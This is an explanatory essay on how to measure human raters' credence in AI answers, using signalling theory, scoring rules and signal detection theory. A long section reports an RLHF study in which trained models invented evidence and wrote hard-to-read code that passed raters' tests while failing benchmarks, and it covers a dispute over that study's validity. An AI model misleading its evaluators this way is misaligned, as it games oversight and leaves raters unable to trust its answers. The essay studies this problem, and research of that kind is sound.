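# Measuring human raters' credences about the correctness of AI answers

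## What a rater's probability is, and how an answer can shift it

Developers of AI systems rely on people, called *raters*, to judge the systems' answers. A rater may mark an answer right or wrong, state a level of confidence in it, bet on it, or pick the better of two answers. Each of these acts reflects the rater's *credence*, the probability that the rater privately assigns to an answer being correct. Researchers cannot observe credences directly, so they infer them from what raters do. Credences matter because a wrong answer can be persuasive, and a rater who is persuaded by it ends up further from the truth than before reading it. Philosophers who study signalling define misleading information by this kind of shift.

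Suppose a rater checks a chatbot's answer to a question about tax law. Before reading the answer, she has no idea whether it will be correct, so her credence that it is correct is 0.5. The answer is fluent, cites a rule and works through an example, and reading it raises her credence to 0.8. But the answer is wrong, because the rule lapsed two years ago.

The vocabulary for such a case comes from the sender-receiver game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes it as a game in which nature picks a *state* (what is in fact the case), a *sender* observes the state and sends a *signal*, and a *receiver* who sees only the signal chooses an act. The payoffs depend on the act and the state together. In the tax case, the chatbot is the sender, its text is the signal, the rater is the receiver, and the state is that the answer is incorrect. Unlike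 Lewis's sender, who always sees the true state, a chatbot may produce a wrong answer without any internal sign that it is wrong.

The *probability shift* is the change in the rater's credence from a stated baseline to just after she reads the answer. The baseline here is her credence just before reading, but the choice of baseline affects the result.

### When a signal is misleading

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes probabilities, which doesn't show whether the change is for the better. In the 2010 edition of his book, he counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Fallis and Lewis quote and examine this condition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. The chatbot's answer is misleading in both ways, since it lowers the probability of the true state, "incorrect",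 from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises that of the false state, "correct", from 0.5 to 0.8.

This condition does not require the rater to end up with a false belief, whereas the older philosophical analysis of deception required both a false belief and an intention to produce it. Fallis and Lewis give the example of a poker player whose large bet does not convince an opponent that the hand is strong, but creates enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Similarly, our rater, with a probability of 0.8, may well not believe the chatbot outright but may still act on its advice.

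Skyrms counts misleading signals as deception only if the sender sends them systematically and benefits from them at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis keep the requirement that the sender benefits but drop the requirement that the receiver is harmed, since people often deceive others for the other person's good, as with white lies. Sender benefit separates deception from accident, as intention did in the older analysis. *Alignment of Language Agents* and *AI Deception* apply this approach to machines. Under the definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an untrue signal that brings the AI no benefit is an error, not deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, likewise sets aside intentions and focuses on whether the signals lead the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system.

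We cannot tell from the rater's credence whether the sender benefits, because it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 regardless of why the chatbot gave the lapsed rule. The chatbot's training data may have been old, or its developer may have rewarded it for answers that raters accept, so that training reinforced whatever made this answer convincing.

Even full knowledge of the payoffs may not settle whether a misleading message is deceptive. In a two-state game from Fallis and Lewis, the receiver starts at 1/2 on each state, and one message raises the probability of the false state to 2/3. The sender then earns 4, where she would have earned 0 had the receiver known the truth, so she benefits on Skyrms's test. But another available message would have earned her 12 without changing the receiver's probabilities. The misleading message also earns less than her average in the actual state (4 against 4.5),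 so under the usual evolutionary dynamics she would come to send it less often. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading message may be a mere accident. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, raises a different objection to functional accounts, which is that they count some perfectly cooperative ways of managing a communication channel as deceptive. An experiment on raters' credences bears only on whether the answer misled them, whatever the right account of benefit is.

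### The shell game

When there are more than two states, Skyrms's condition can count evidence as misleading even if it only rules out a false possibility. Fallis and Lewis imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a passer-by lift the third, which is empty. The passer-by's probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, the probability of a false state, the first cup, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so Skyrms's condition counts the look under the third cup as misleading. But the probability of the true state has risen in the same ratio.

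More strangely, Skyrms's condition can count both a signal and a later signal that reverses its effect as misleading. In another example from Fallis and Lewis, the first of three states is the true one and the receiver starts with a probability of 1/3 on each. A signal that moves her to 2/5 on each of the first two states and 1/5 on the third counts as misleading because the second state, which is false, becomes more probable. A signal that then returns her to 1/3 on each also counts as misleading, because the third state, also false, becomes more probable.

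The shell game has the same numbers as a case Skyrms used, in which the sender sends one message in states 1 and 2 and another in state 3. The first message moves the receiver's probabilities for the three states to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Skyrms called this deception. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, disagreed, arguing that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth," since the sender's message is true, though weaker than what she knows.

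Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's central idea, that a misleading signal moves probabilities away from the truth, but propose a different way to measure the distance. On their account, a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. A measure of inaccuracy gives a penalty that grows as the probabilities move away from certainty in the true state. The two most common measures are the *log penalty* and the *Brier penalty*. The log penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the true state. The Brier penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and its ideal value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. In the shell game, the log penalty falls from 1.10 to 0.69 and the Brier penalty from 0.67 to 0.50.

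Some cases remain hard when there are three or more states. Suppose the second state is true and a signal moves the receiver from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). The true state loses probability, but the probability of one false state falls to zero, and it is not obvious that the loss outweighs the gain. Fallis and Lewis argue that it does by comparing both points with a third, (2/3, 1/3, 0). This third point is no more accurate than the start, because it gives the true state the same 1/3 and puts all the rest on one false state. The end point is less accurate than the third point, because it gives less probability to the true state and more to the first, false state. The end point is therefore less accurate than the start.

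The Brier penalty can rise even when a receiver only discards a falsehood. If the receiver assigns probabilities (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to three states and the first is true, eliminating the third changes the probabilities to (1/4, 3/4, 0) and raises the penalty from 1.102 to 1.125. Fallis and Lewis have argued from principles about such eliminations that the Brier rule is not a good measure of accuracy. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, considers this conclusion somewhat hasty.

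None of this arises when the only states are "correct" and "incorrect". The two probabilities sum to 1, so if the true state loses 0.3, the false state gains 0.3, and the two halves of Skyrms's condition always hold or fail together. Any reasonable measure of inaccuracy therefore rises when the true state loses probability and falls when it gains probability. Ruling out the false state is also harmless, because it makes the rater certain of the true one. For a rater who judges a single answer as right or wrong, Skyrms's condition and the Fallis and Lewis remedy are equivalent.

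That agreement depends on how the experimenter divides up the possibilities. Suppose a tax question has three candidate answers, A, B and C, and B is the true one. The rater knows that the chatbot's answer is A, and gives each candidate a probability of 1/3. She then reads a sound argument from the chatbot that rules out C. Her probabilities move to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in the shell game, and her log penalty on the tax question falls by 0.41. But her credence that *the chatbot's answer is correct* has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and the answer is wrong, so her log penalty on that two-state question rises by 0.29. The argument made her more accurate about tax law but less accurate about whether the chatbot was right. An experiment that asks only whether the answer is correct will detect her loss of accuracy about the chatbot and miss her gain on the tax question.

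### Five measures of one shift

Several measures of a probability shift are in common use, and they differ in more than scale. In the table, p is the rater's credence in "correct" before reading and q is her credence after. The formulas for the two penalties assume that the answer is incorrect. The last column applies the same formulas to a rater who was already confident and becomes more so. Values with logarithms are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), except for the change in log-odds, which is usually given without a unit.

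| Measure | Formula | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | q − p | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Change in log-odds | ln[q/(1−q)] − ln[p/(1−p)] | 1.39 | 2.40 |
| Added log penalty | ln[(1−p)/(1−q)] | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Added Brier penalty | q² − p² | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of posterior from prior | q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−p)] | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The Brier figure includes only the squared error on "correct". Adding the equal error on "incorrect", as in the three-cup sums above, doubles the figure to 0.78.

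The difference and the change in log-odds are positive if the rater's credence in "correct" rose and negative if it fell, whether or not the answer was in fact correct. To say that a rise of 0.30 took the rater away from the truth, the experimenter also needs the *answer key*, the trusted record of which answers are correct. The two penalties already take into account whether the answer was correct, so a positive value means that the rater moved away from the truth and a negative value means that she moved towards it.

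The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Godfrey-Smith reports as Skyrms's preferred measure of the quantity of information in a signal, doesn't show whether a rater's probability rose or fell. Skyrms describes a signal's content as a list with one entry per state, the logarithm of the new probability over the old. In the tax case, the entries are +0.47 nats for "correct" and −0.92 nats for "incorrect". The divergence is the average of these entries weighted by the new probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, which comes to 0.19 nats. It is never negative, and a rater who read the same wrong answer and dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, as she should, would also score 0.19.

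The last column matters for ranking answers by how badly they misled raters. The opening case is the larger shift when measured by the difference, the Brier penalty or the divergence, but the move from 0.9 to 0.99 is much larger by log-odds or the log penalty because it cuts the probability of the truth by a factor of ten. The log penalty also has no upper limit, so a single rater who assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer makes the average infinite. The Brier penalty, as calculated in the table, never exceeds 1.

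Log-odds are convenient for comparing raters who start from different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the signal's probability if the answer is correct to its probability if the answer is incorrect. The rater in the tax case went from odds of 1:1 to 4:1, so she treated the text as four times as probable from a correct answer as from an incorrect one, and her log-odds rose by ln 4, or 1.39. A rater who began at 0.8 and gave the text the same weight would finish at odds of 16:1, or a probability of 0.94. Her probability would rise by only 0.14, but her log-odds would also rise by 1.39.

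Experimenters also have reason to look at the rater's final credence, not only at how far it moved. Godfrey-Smith argues that a receiver acts on how the world probably is, and that once she knows this, learning how the probabilities changed is of no further use to her. A rater who moves from 0.79 to 0.8 will make the same decision as one who moves from 0.5 to 0.8. An experimenter can use the shift to measure what the answer contributed and the final credence to predict what the rater is likely to do.

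### Report, credence and frequency

So far we have taken the credences 0.5 and 0.8 as given, but an experimenter sees only the rater's *report*, which may be a click on "correct", a number in a box, a bet or a choice. A rater with a credence of 0.8 may type 70 because she avoids high numbers, or 90 because she likes emphatic ones. A rater's report function is the rule that maps her credence to her report, and it can differ between raters.

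A credence can also differ from the *frequency* with which answers of that kind are correct. Signalling models usually don't allow for this difference. Godfrey-Smith explains that when Skyrms writes that a signal changes the probability of a state, he means only that the probability of the state given the signal differs from its probability without the signal, and the sender's dispositions fix both. In the two-state game above, the sender sends the misleading message three quarters of the time in state 1 and three eighths of the time in state 2. The states are equally common, so state 1 holds with a frequency of 2/3 when the message arrives. Fallis and Lewis then assume that the receiver responds optimally to the sender's strategy, as if he knew it, so his credence is also 2/3. Evolution or long learning might produce such a receiver, and Fallis and Lewis note that their framework does not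 depend on the assumption. Skyrms had a further reason to use probabilities rather than credences, since he wanted the theory to cover bacteria.

Human raters may never have learnt how often answers like the one they are rating are correct. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are correct, rising to 55% for answers as fluent as the tax answer. Fluency then shifts the frequency of correct answers by 0.05, while the rater's credence shifts by 0.30.

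Fireflies show how such a gap can open and close. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of *Photinus* females, lure *Photinus* males and eat them. According to Fallis and Lewis, the false signal was misleading when the mimicry began, because it made a real mate seem much more probable than a predator. At equilibrium, the males' probabilities reflect how common the mimics are. The signal then rules out only the possibility that no female of either kind is nearby, and the relative probability of mate and predator stays the same. Fallis and Lewis therefore accept the awkward conclusion that the signal no longer misleads. *Animal deception and the content of signals*, also by Fallis and Lewis, offers an account of what signals mean on which the male is misled after all. Raters who face a new AI system may be more like the males when the mimicry began, because they formed their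 expectations on other senders.

"Answers of that kind" can be defined in more than one way. Gregory McWhirter's 2016 account of deception, which Fallis and Lewis discuss and reject as a definition, depends on a receiver who knows how the average sender behaves but not how this one does. If 80% of confident tax answers from all chatbots are correct, but only 40% of those from this chatbot are, a credence of 0.8 matches the first frequency and is twice the second.

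A rater whose credences match the actual frequencies can still be misled by a wrong answer. Suppose that 80% of answers like the one she read are correct. A credence of 0.8 is then exactly right as a policy for such answers, but she moves away from the truth on the one in five that is wrong, including this one. She moves towards the truth on the other four, and her average log penalty over all five falls from 0.69 to 0.50. This gain of 0.19 equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the table, as the average gain always does when credence and frequency agree. If only 55% of such answers are correct, the same shift raises her average penalty by 0.15. She breaks even when about 66% are correct.

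*Calibration* and *discrimination* describe a rater's performance over many answers. A rater is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers she rates at 80% are correct. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones. If half the answers in a set are correct, a rater who gives every answer 50% has perfect calibration and no discrimination. A rater who gives 90% to every correct answer and 60% to every incorrect one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, because none of the answers she rates at 60% are correct.

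A persuasive style can damage a rater's calibration without affecting her discrimination. If it added 1.39 to a calibrated rater's log-odds on every answer, right or wrong, her credences would keep their order, so her discrimination would not change, but she would give 80% to answers that deserved 50%. Her shift on the lapsed tax rule would look the same as the shift of the rater whose 0.8 was exactly right as a policy. An experimenter needs many answers, and a key showing which are correct, to tell the two raters apart.

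## Accept-or-reject judgments

In the simplest kind of report, a rater marks an answer correct or incorrect. Her judgment depends on her credence and on what she stands to gain or lose by accepting the answer.

Suppose that rejecting an answer leaves the rater where she was, accepting a correct answer gains her G, and accepting a wrong one costs her L. If her credence is p, accepting is worth pG − (1−p)L on average. This is positive when p is greater than

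t = L/(L+G),

which is her *acceptance threshold*. If the stakes are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer costs three times what a correct one gains (L = 3G), the threshold is 0.75. The rater in the tax case, with a credence of 0.8, would accept the chatbot's answer either way. A colleague with a credence of 0.7 would accept it at equal stakes and reject it if L = 3G.

A shift in a rater's credence changes her verdict only if it crosses the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 adds 2.74 to her log-odds but leaves the verdict at "correct". A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.40 but changes the verdict from "incorrect" to "correct". At a threshold of 0.75, the larger rise changes the verdict and the smaller one leaves it at "incorrect".

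If the threshold stays fixed, a change from "incorrect" to "correct" shows that the rater's credence rose, but the rise could be almost any size. An unchanged verdict doesn't show whether her credence rose or fell. If she accepts an answer twice at a threshold of 0.5, her credence may have moved by up to 0.5 in either direction. If the stakes change between two verdicts, the verdict can reverse while her credence stays the same.

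### Threshold or discrimination?

When raters start to accept more wrong answers, they may have become less demanding, or they may have become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. *Signal detection theory* separates these two changes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out its basic form, in which each answer gives the rater an impression of how correct it looks. These impressions follow one bell curve for correct answers and another, with the same spread, for incorrect ones. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the rater can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The rater accepts an answer when her impression exceeds a cut-off, the *criterion*.

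An experimenter can estimate both quantities from two acceptance rates: H, the share of correct answers that raters accept, and F, the *false positive rate*, which is the share of incorrect answers that they accept. Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion x of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two curves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this model to people who take or refuse advice from an AI system. A negative c indicates a tendency to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c a tendency to reject it.

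Suppose half the answers in a set are correct. Ann accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, while Ben accepts 60% and 20%. Both are right 70% of the time and have a d′ of 1.09. But c is −0.29 for Ann and +0.29 for Ben, and Ann accepts twice as many incorrect answers as Ben. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI assistance often miss such differences because they measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI.

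Bayes' rule connects the criterion to the acceptance threshold. A rater accepts when her odds that the answer is correct exceed L/G. Her impression must therefore be more probable from a correct answer than from an incorrect one by a factor of at least

(L/G) × (share of answers that are incorrect)/(share that are correct).

In the bell-curve model, the natural logarithm of this factor is c × d′. For Ann it is −0.32, so her factor is 0.72 and her threshold is 0.42. Ben's threshold is 0.58. These conversions assume that Ann and Ben know how many of the answers are correct and weigh their impressions as Bayes' rule requires. The formula also shows that a lenient criterion can be sensible. If 80% of answers are correct and the stakes are equal, the factor is only 1/4. *Beyond AI advice* likewise finds that a tendency to accept improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person it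 advises.

However, a change in c doesn't prove that the acceptance threshold changed. For example, the persuasive style discussed above adds 1.39 to a rater's log-odds on every answer, right or wrong. If her threshold is 0.5, she will accept every answer to which she would otherwise have given a credence above 0.2. She will therefore give the same verdicts as an unaffected rater with a threshold of 0.2, and both will have the same d′ and the same c. But the style raised the first rater's credence in wrong answers, while the unaffected rater merely thinks that accepting a wrong answer does little harm. An experimenter who doesn't know the raters' stakes can't tell from their verdicts which of them the style affected.

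A change in discrimination can be easier to recognise. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F, so if raters accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones, their discrimination must have improved. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a pattern like this on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When participants saw only the AI's prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct predictions and corrected 27.5% of its errors. When they also saw an explanation from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

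Explanations helped much less in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which reports an experiment from August 2024 with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight factual questions. For each, they chose between two answers after reading a response based on GPT-4o, which was a current model at the time. The experimenters varied whether the AI's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it listed sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI, and the d′ and c calculated from these rates.

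| Response included | Agreed when AI correct | Agreed when AI incorrect | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that participants agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is partly because the experimenters chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so a wrong response often matched what participants already believed. Adding an explanation to a bare answer made participants more inclined to agree whether the AI was right or wrong, and c fell by 0.25. Adding sources left c almost unchanged but raised d′ by 0.48. In the paper's own regressions, sources also had significantly different effects on agreement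 with correct and incorrect answers, while the paper reports no such difference for explanations. The values in the table come from rates pooled over many people and questions, so they describe the group rather than individual participants.

A rise in H alone is harder to interpret. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised adherence to correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but participants overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The overall measure of appropriate reliance improved, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

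### Raters and a model trained to please

The best-known experiment on false positives concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve of convincing errors, this training may make errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge outputs that the same model produced before and after RLHF.

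The experiments used two tasks. In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the benchmark. The underlying models were LLaMA-2-7B (from 2023) for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B (described by its developers in January 2024) for programming. Both were small even for their time, so we can't infer from the results how often current systems mislead people.

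The experimenters trained the reading model with two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated human judgments of answers and arguments. The other was general and learned from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

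Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The experimenters sampled 250 questions from each dataset. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Since the experimenters also assigned the questions at random, there is little reason to think that stakes or initial credences differed between the conditions.

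Wen and colleagues asked raters to give their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They counted anything above 50% as acceptance and everything else, including "unsure", as rejection. A rise in confidence from 50% to 75% therefore turned a rejection into an acceptance, but a rise from 75% to 100% did not change the verdict. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, instead left "Not sure" responses out of its calculation of d′.

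False positive rates rose in all three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that the rates covered the same questions.

| Task and source of reward | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Rater error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
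| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rates are based on fewer than the 250 questions in the sample. On 200 of them, the two versions of the model were either both right or both wrong, in roughly equal numbers, so both were wrong on about 100. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs, so the increase was not due to a few gullible raters. Raters also spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

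With the general reward model, RLHF raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 9.4 percentage points and their error rate (the share they misjudged) by 7.4 points, while the share of outputs that were correct fell by 1.8 points. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts every wrongly accepted output twice and every correct output once. The share of outputs that raters wrongly accepted therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points, which is almost the whole rise in approval. In terms of signal detection theory, these figures suggest that discrimination fell, because a more lenient criterion would also have led raters to accept noticeably more of the correct answers. But d′, which measures discrimination, depends on the answers as well as on the rater, and here the wrong answers were harder to recognise while the raters were no less able.

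The raters' comments and the outputs suggest why. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up arguing for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented evidence, including statistics, that raters found more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read after RLHF, and it could pass all of a rater's tests while failing most of the benchmark's.

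### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline, which would make any misleading behaviour an unintended result of ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the training.

They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full passages, it judged the cut version insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the passage. This gave the model, which had little chance of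 being right, a strong incentive to sound convincing. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward again rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. Next, they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% after RLHF in the original experiment, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

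This replication covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues recruited no human raters, so it doesn't show how often people would have accepted the new model's wrong answers. It also doesn't show that the missing text was the whole cause, although they claim it was. When they cut the passages and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. Changing the model and prompts was therefore enough to remove the pattern, and they didn't test which of the two changes mattered.

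Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since the study was a *model organism*, a system that researchers build to study a failure. They had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that common training software cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They hid the passage from the reward model to mimic people who have no time to check a long document. They still considered the effect on real raters unintended, because the reward models' flaws differed enough from those of real raters.

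The reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a demonstration, but it fits poorly with the original paper, which doesn't mention either limitation and describes its methods as standard. We therefore can't safely treat the increases as typical of RLHF. But the dispute is about why the answers became more convincing. Raters still accepted more of the wrong answers produced after this training, whether or not the training was realistic.

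### How far did credence move?

A false positive rate is a share of verdicts, which can differ from the raters' average credence. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, analysed the same gap in surveys that ask people whether they expect to do something, such as have a child or take a job. He assumed that people answer "yes" if their probability of doing it is above 1/2. If everyone's probability is 0.51, everyone says yes, although only about half will do it.

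The same reasoning gives bounds on raters' mean credence. Suppose raters accept a share *a* of the answers, all using the same threshold *t*. Each accepted answer has a credence between *t* and 1, and each rejected answer a credence between 0 and *t*, so the mean credence is between *at* and *t* + *a*(1 − *t*). If *t* = 0.5, the bounds are *a*/2 and (1 + *a*)/2, which are always 0.5 apart, however many raters take part.

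We can apply these bounds to the reading task with the general reward model, as if we knew only the verdicts and every rater had a threshold of 0.5. Before RLHF, raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers, so their mean credence in those answers was between 0.23 and 0.73. After RLHF, they accepted 70.2%, so the mean was between 0.35 and 0.85. The mean could therefore have fallen by as much as 0.38 or risen by as much as 0.62.

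Mean credence could have fallen, because verdicts don't show how strongly raters hold their views. Suppose that before RLHF, raters were certain that the 46.7% of answers they accepted were correct, and gave the rest a credence of 0.45. After RLHF, they gave 0.55 to the 70.2% they accepted and zero to the rest. Their mean credence would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.39, even though the false positive rate rose by half. This is unlikely, but the verdicts alone can't rule it out.

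More than half of the credences were at or below 0.5 before RLHF and more than half were above it afterwards, so the verdicts do show that the median rose. The same is true for the task-specific reward model. For programs, raters accepted fewer than half of the wrong outputs both before and after RLHF, so the verdicts don't show even which way the median moved.

Further assumptions can settle whether the mean credence rose or fell. If credences are spread symmetrically around their mean, the mean equals the median, and both reading results imply a rise. If we instead assume that RLHF increased the share of credences above every level, not just above 0.5, the mean must have risen in all three settings, but with the general reward model the rise could be anything from almost nothing to 0.62.

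To estimate the size of the shift, an experimenter must also assume a shape and a spread for the distribution of raters' credences. If raters' log-odds follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation before and after RLHF, then with the general reward model the average log-odds rose by z(0.702) − z(0.467), or 0.61 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1, the median credence rose from 0.48 to 0.63. If it is 2, the median rose from 0.46 to 0.74. Verdicts at a single threshold fit both cases equally well. Wen and colleagues collected finer confidence ratings, but because of the way they paid raters, they caution against reading these ratings as true probabilities.

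These calculations also assume that the threshold is known. If the threshold could have changed, a rise in acceptance from 46.7% to 70.2% is compatible with no change in credence. Manski's data give some reason to doubt that people reliably say yes only when their credence is above 1/2. He compared what young Americans said in 1973 about their plans for the following October with what they reported doing then. Among men who expected to be working, 80% were, which fits his assumptions. But among men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, only 16% were. These men may have overestimated their chances or said yes to possibilities they thought improbable.

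Verdicts at several known thresholds would narrow the bounds. If raters judged the same answers at stakes that put the threshold at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, their verdicts would place each credence, and therefore the mean, within an interval 0.25 wide. Manski recommends asking people for the probability itself, which would identify the mean exactly if they reported their credences faithfully.

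## Confidence scales

A verdict shows only which side of a threshold a rater's credence is on. On a *confidence scale*, the rater reports the credence itself, or something close to it. The rater in the tax case might drag a slider to 80, tick a box marked 75%, choose the words "very likely", or mark the answer correct and add that she is 80% sure. She has to express how certain she feels as one of the available responses, and some formats preserve more information about her credence than others.

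### Four formats

A slider or number box from 0 to 100 has the finest steps. It also covers the whole range from "certainly incorrect" to "certainly correct", so an experimenter can measure a shift in credence by subtracting one report from another.

A five-point scale, such as the 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% that Wen and colleagues offered their raters, loses more detail. If a rater picks the nearest point, 75% can stand for any credence from 62.5% to 87.5%, and 100% for any higher credence. The table shows how a rater who always picks the nearest available response would report three shifts in credence.

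| Format | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 0 to 100 | 52 to 60 | 50 to 80 | 90 to 99 |
| Multiples of ten | 50 to 60 | 50 to 80 | 90 to 100 |
| Five points | 50 to 50 | 50 to 75 | 100 to 100 |
| Verdict, then confidence from 50 to 100 | "correct", 52 to 60 | either verdict, 50, to "correct", 80 | "correct", 90 to 99 |

The five-point scale misses the first shift, which is small, but it also misses the last, which is the largest of the three in log-odds (2.40). Reports of 100% are a problem on any scale because the log-odds of a probability of 1 are infinite.

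Coarse steps do less harm to an average over many raters if their credences are well spread out. Suppose an answer raises every rater's credence by 0.05. On the five-point scale, about one rater in five will cross into the range of the next point and report a rise of 0.25, so the average reported rise is still 0.05. But if every rater starts at exactly 0.5, a rise to 0.6 changes no reports, while a rise to 0.65 moves every report from 50 to 75 and overstates the shift by 0.1. A five-point scale is therefore least reliable when raters start close together, as they may well do if they know nothing about a question before they read the answer.

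Verbal labels add further uncertainty because people attach different numbers to the same words. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes an online experiment in which 924 people interpreted phrases from a US intelligence standard that gives each phrase a range. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5 to 20%. The average correspondence between readers' interpretations and the standard was 32% without guidance and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Raters choose phrases rather than interpret them, but an experimenter who converts a rater's "very unlikely" into a number still has to work out what number she meant. Even with an agreed range, a rise in credence from 0.06 to 0.19 would leave the label unchanged, although it adds 1.30 to the log-odds, almost as much as the shift in the tax case.

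In the fourth format, the rater gives a verdict and then her confidence in it, from 50 (a guess) to 100 (certain). If she says "correct" with confidence *c*, her credence that the answer is correct is *c*/100, and if she says "incorrect", it is 1 − *c*/100. The experimenter needs both the verdict and the confidence to calculate her credence. For example, a rater who moves from "incorrect, 60" to "correct, 60" has raised her credence from 0.4 to 0.6, but her confidence hasn't changed.

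### Rounding and the ambiguous 50

People mostly use only a few of the 101 numbers on a 0–100 scale. When people rated their own health on such a scale, 89% of scores ended in 0 and another 9% in 5, according to *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*. People also round when they state probabilities. Manski and Molinari, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), found strong evidence of this in answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of various future events. Some people rounded much more than others.

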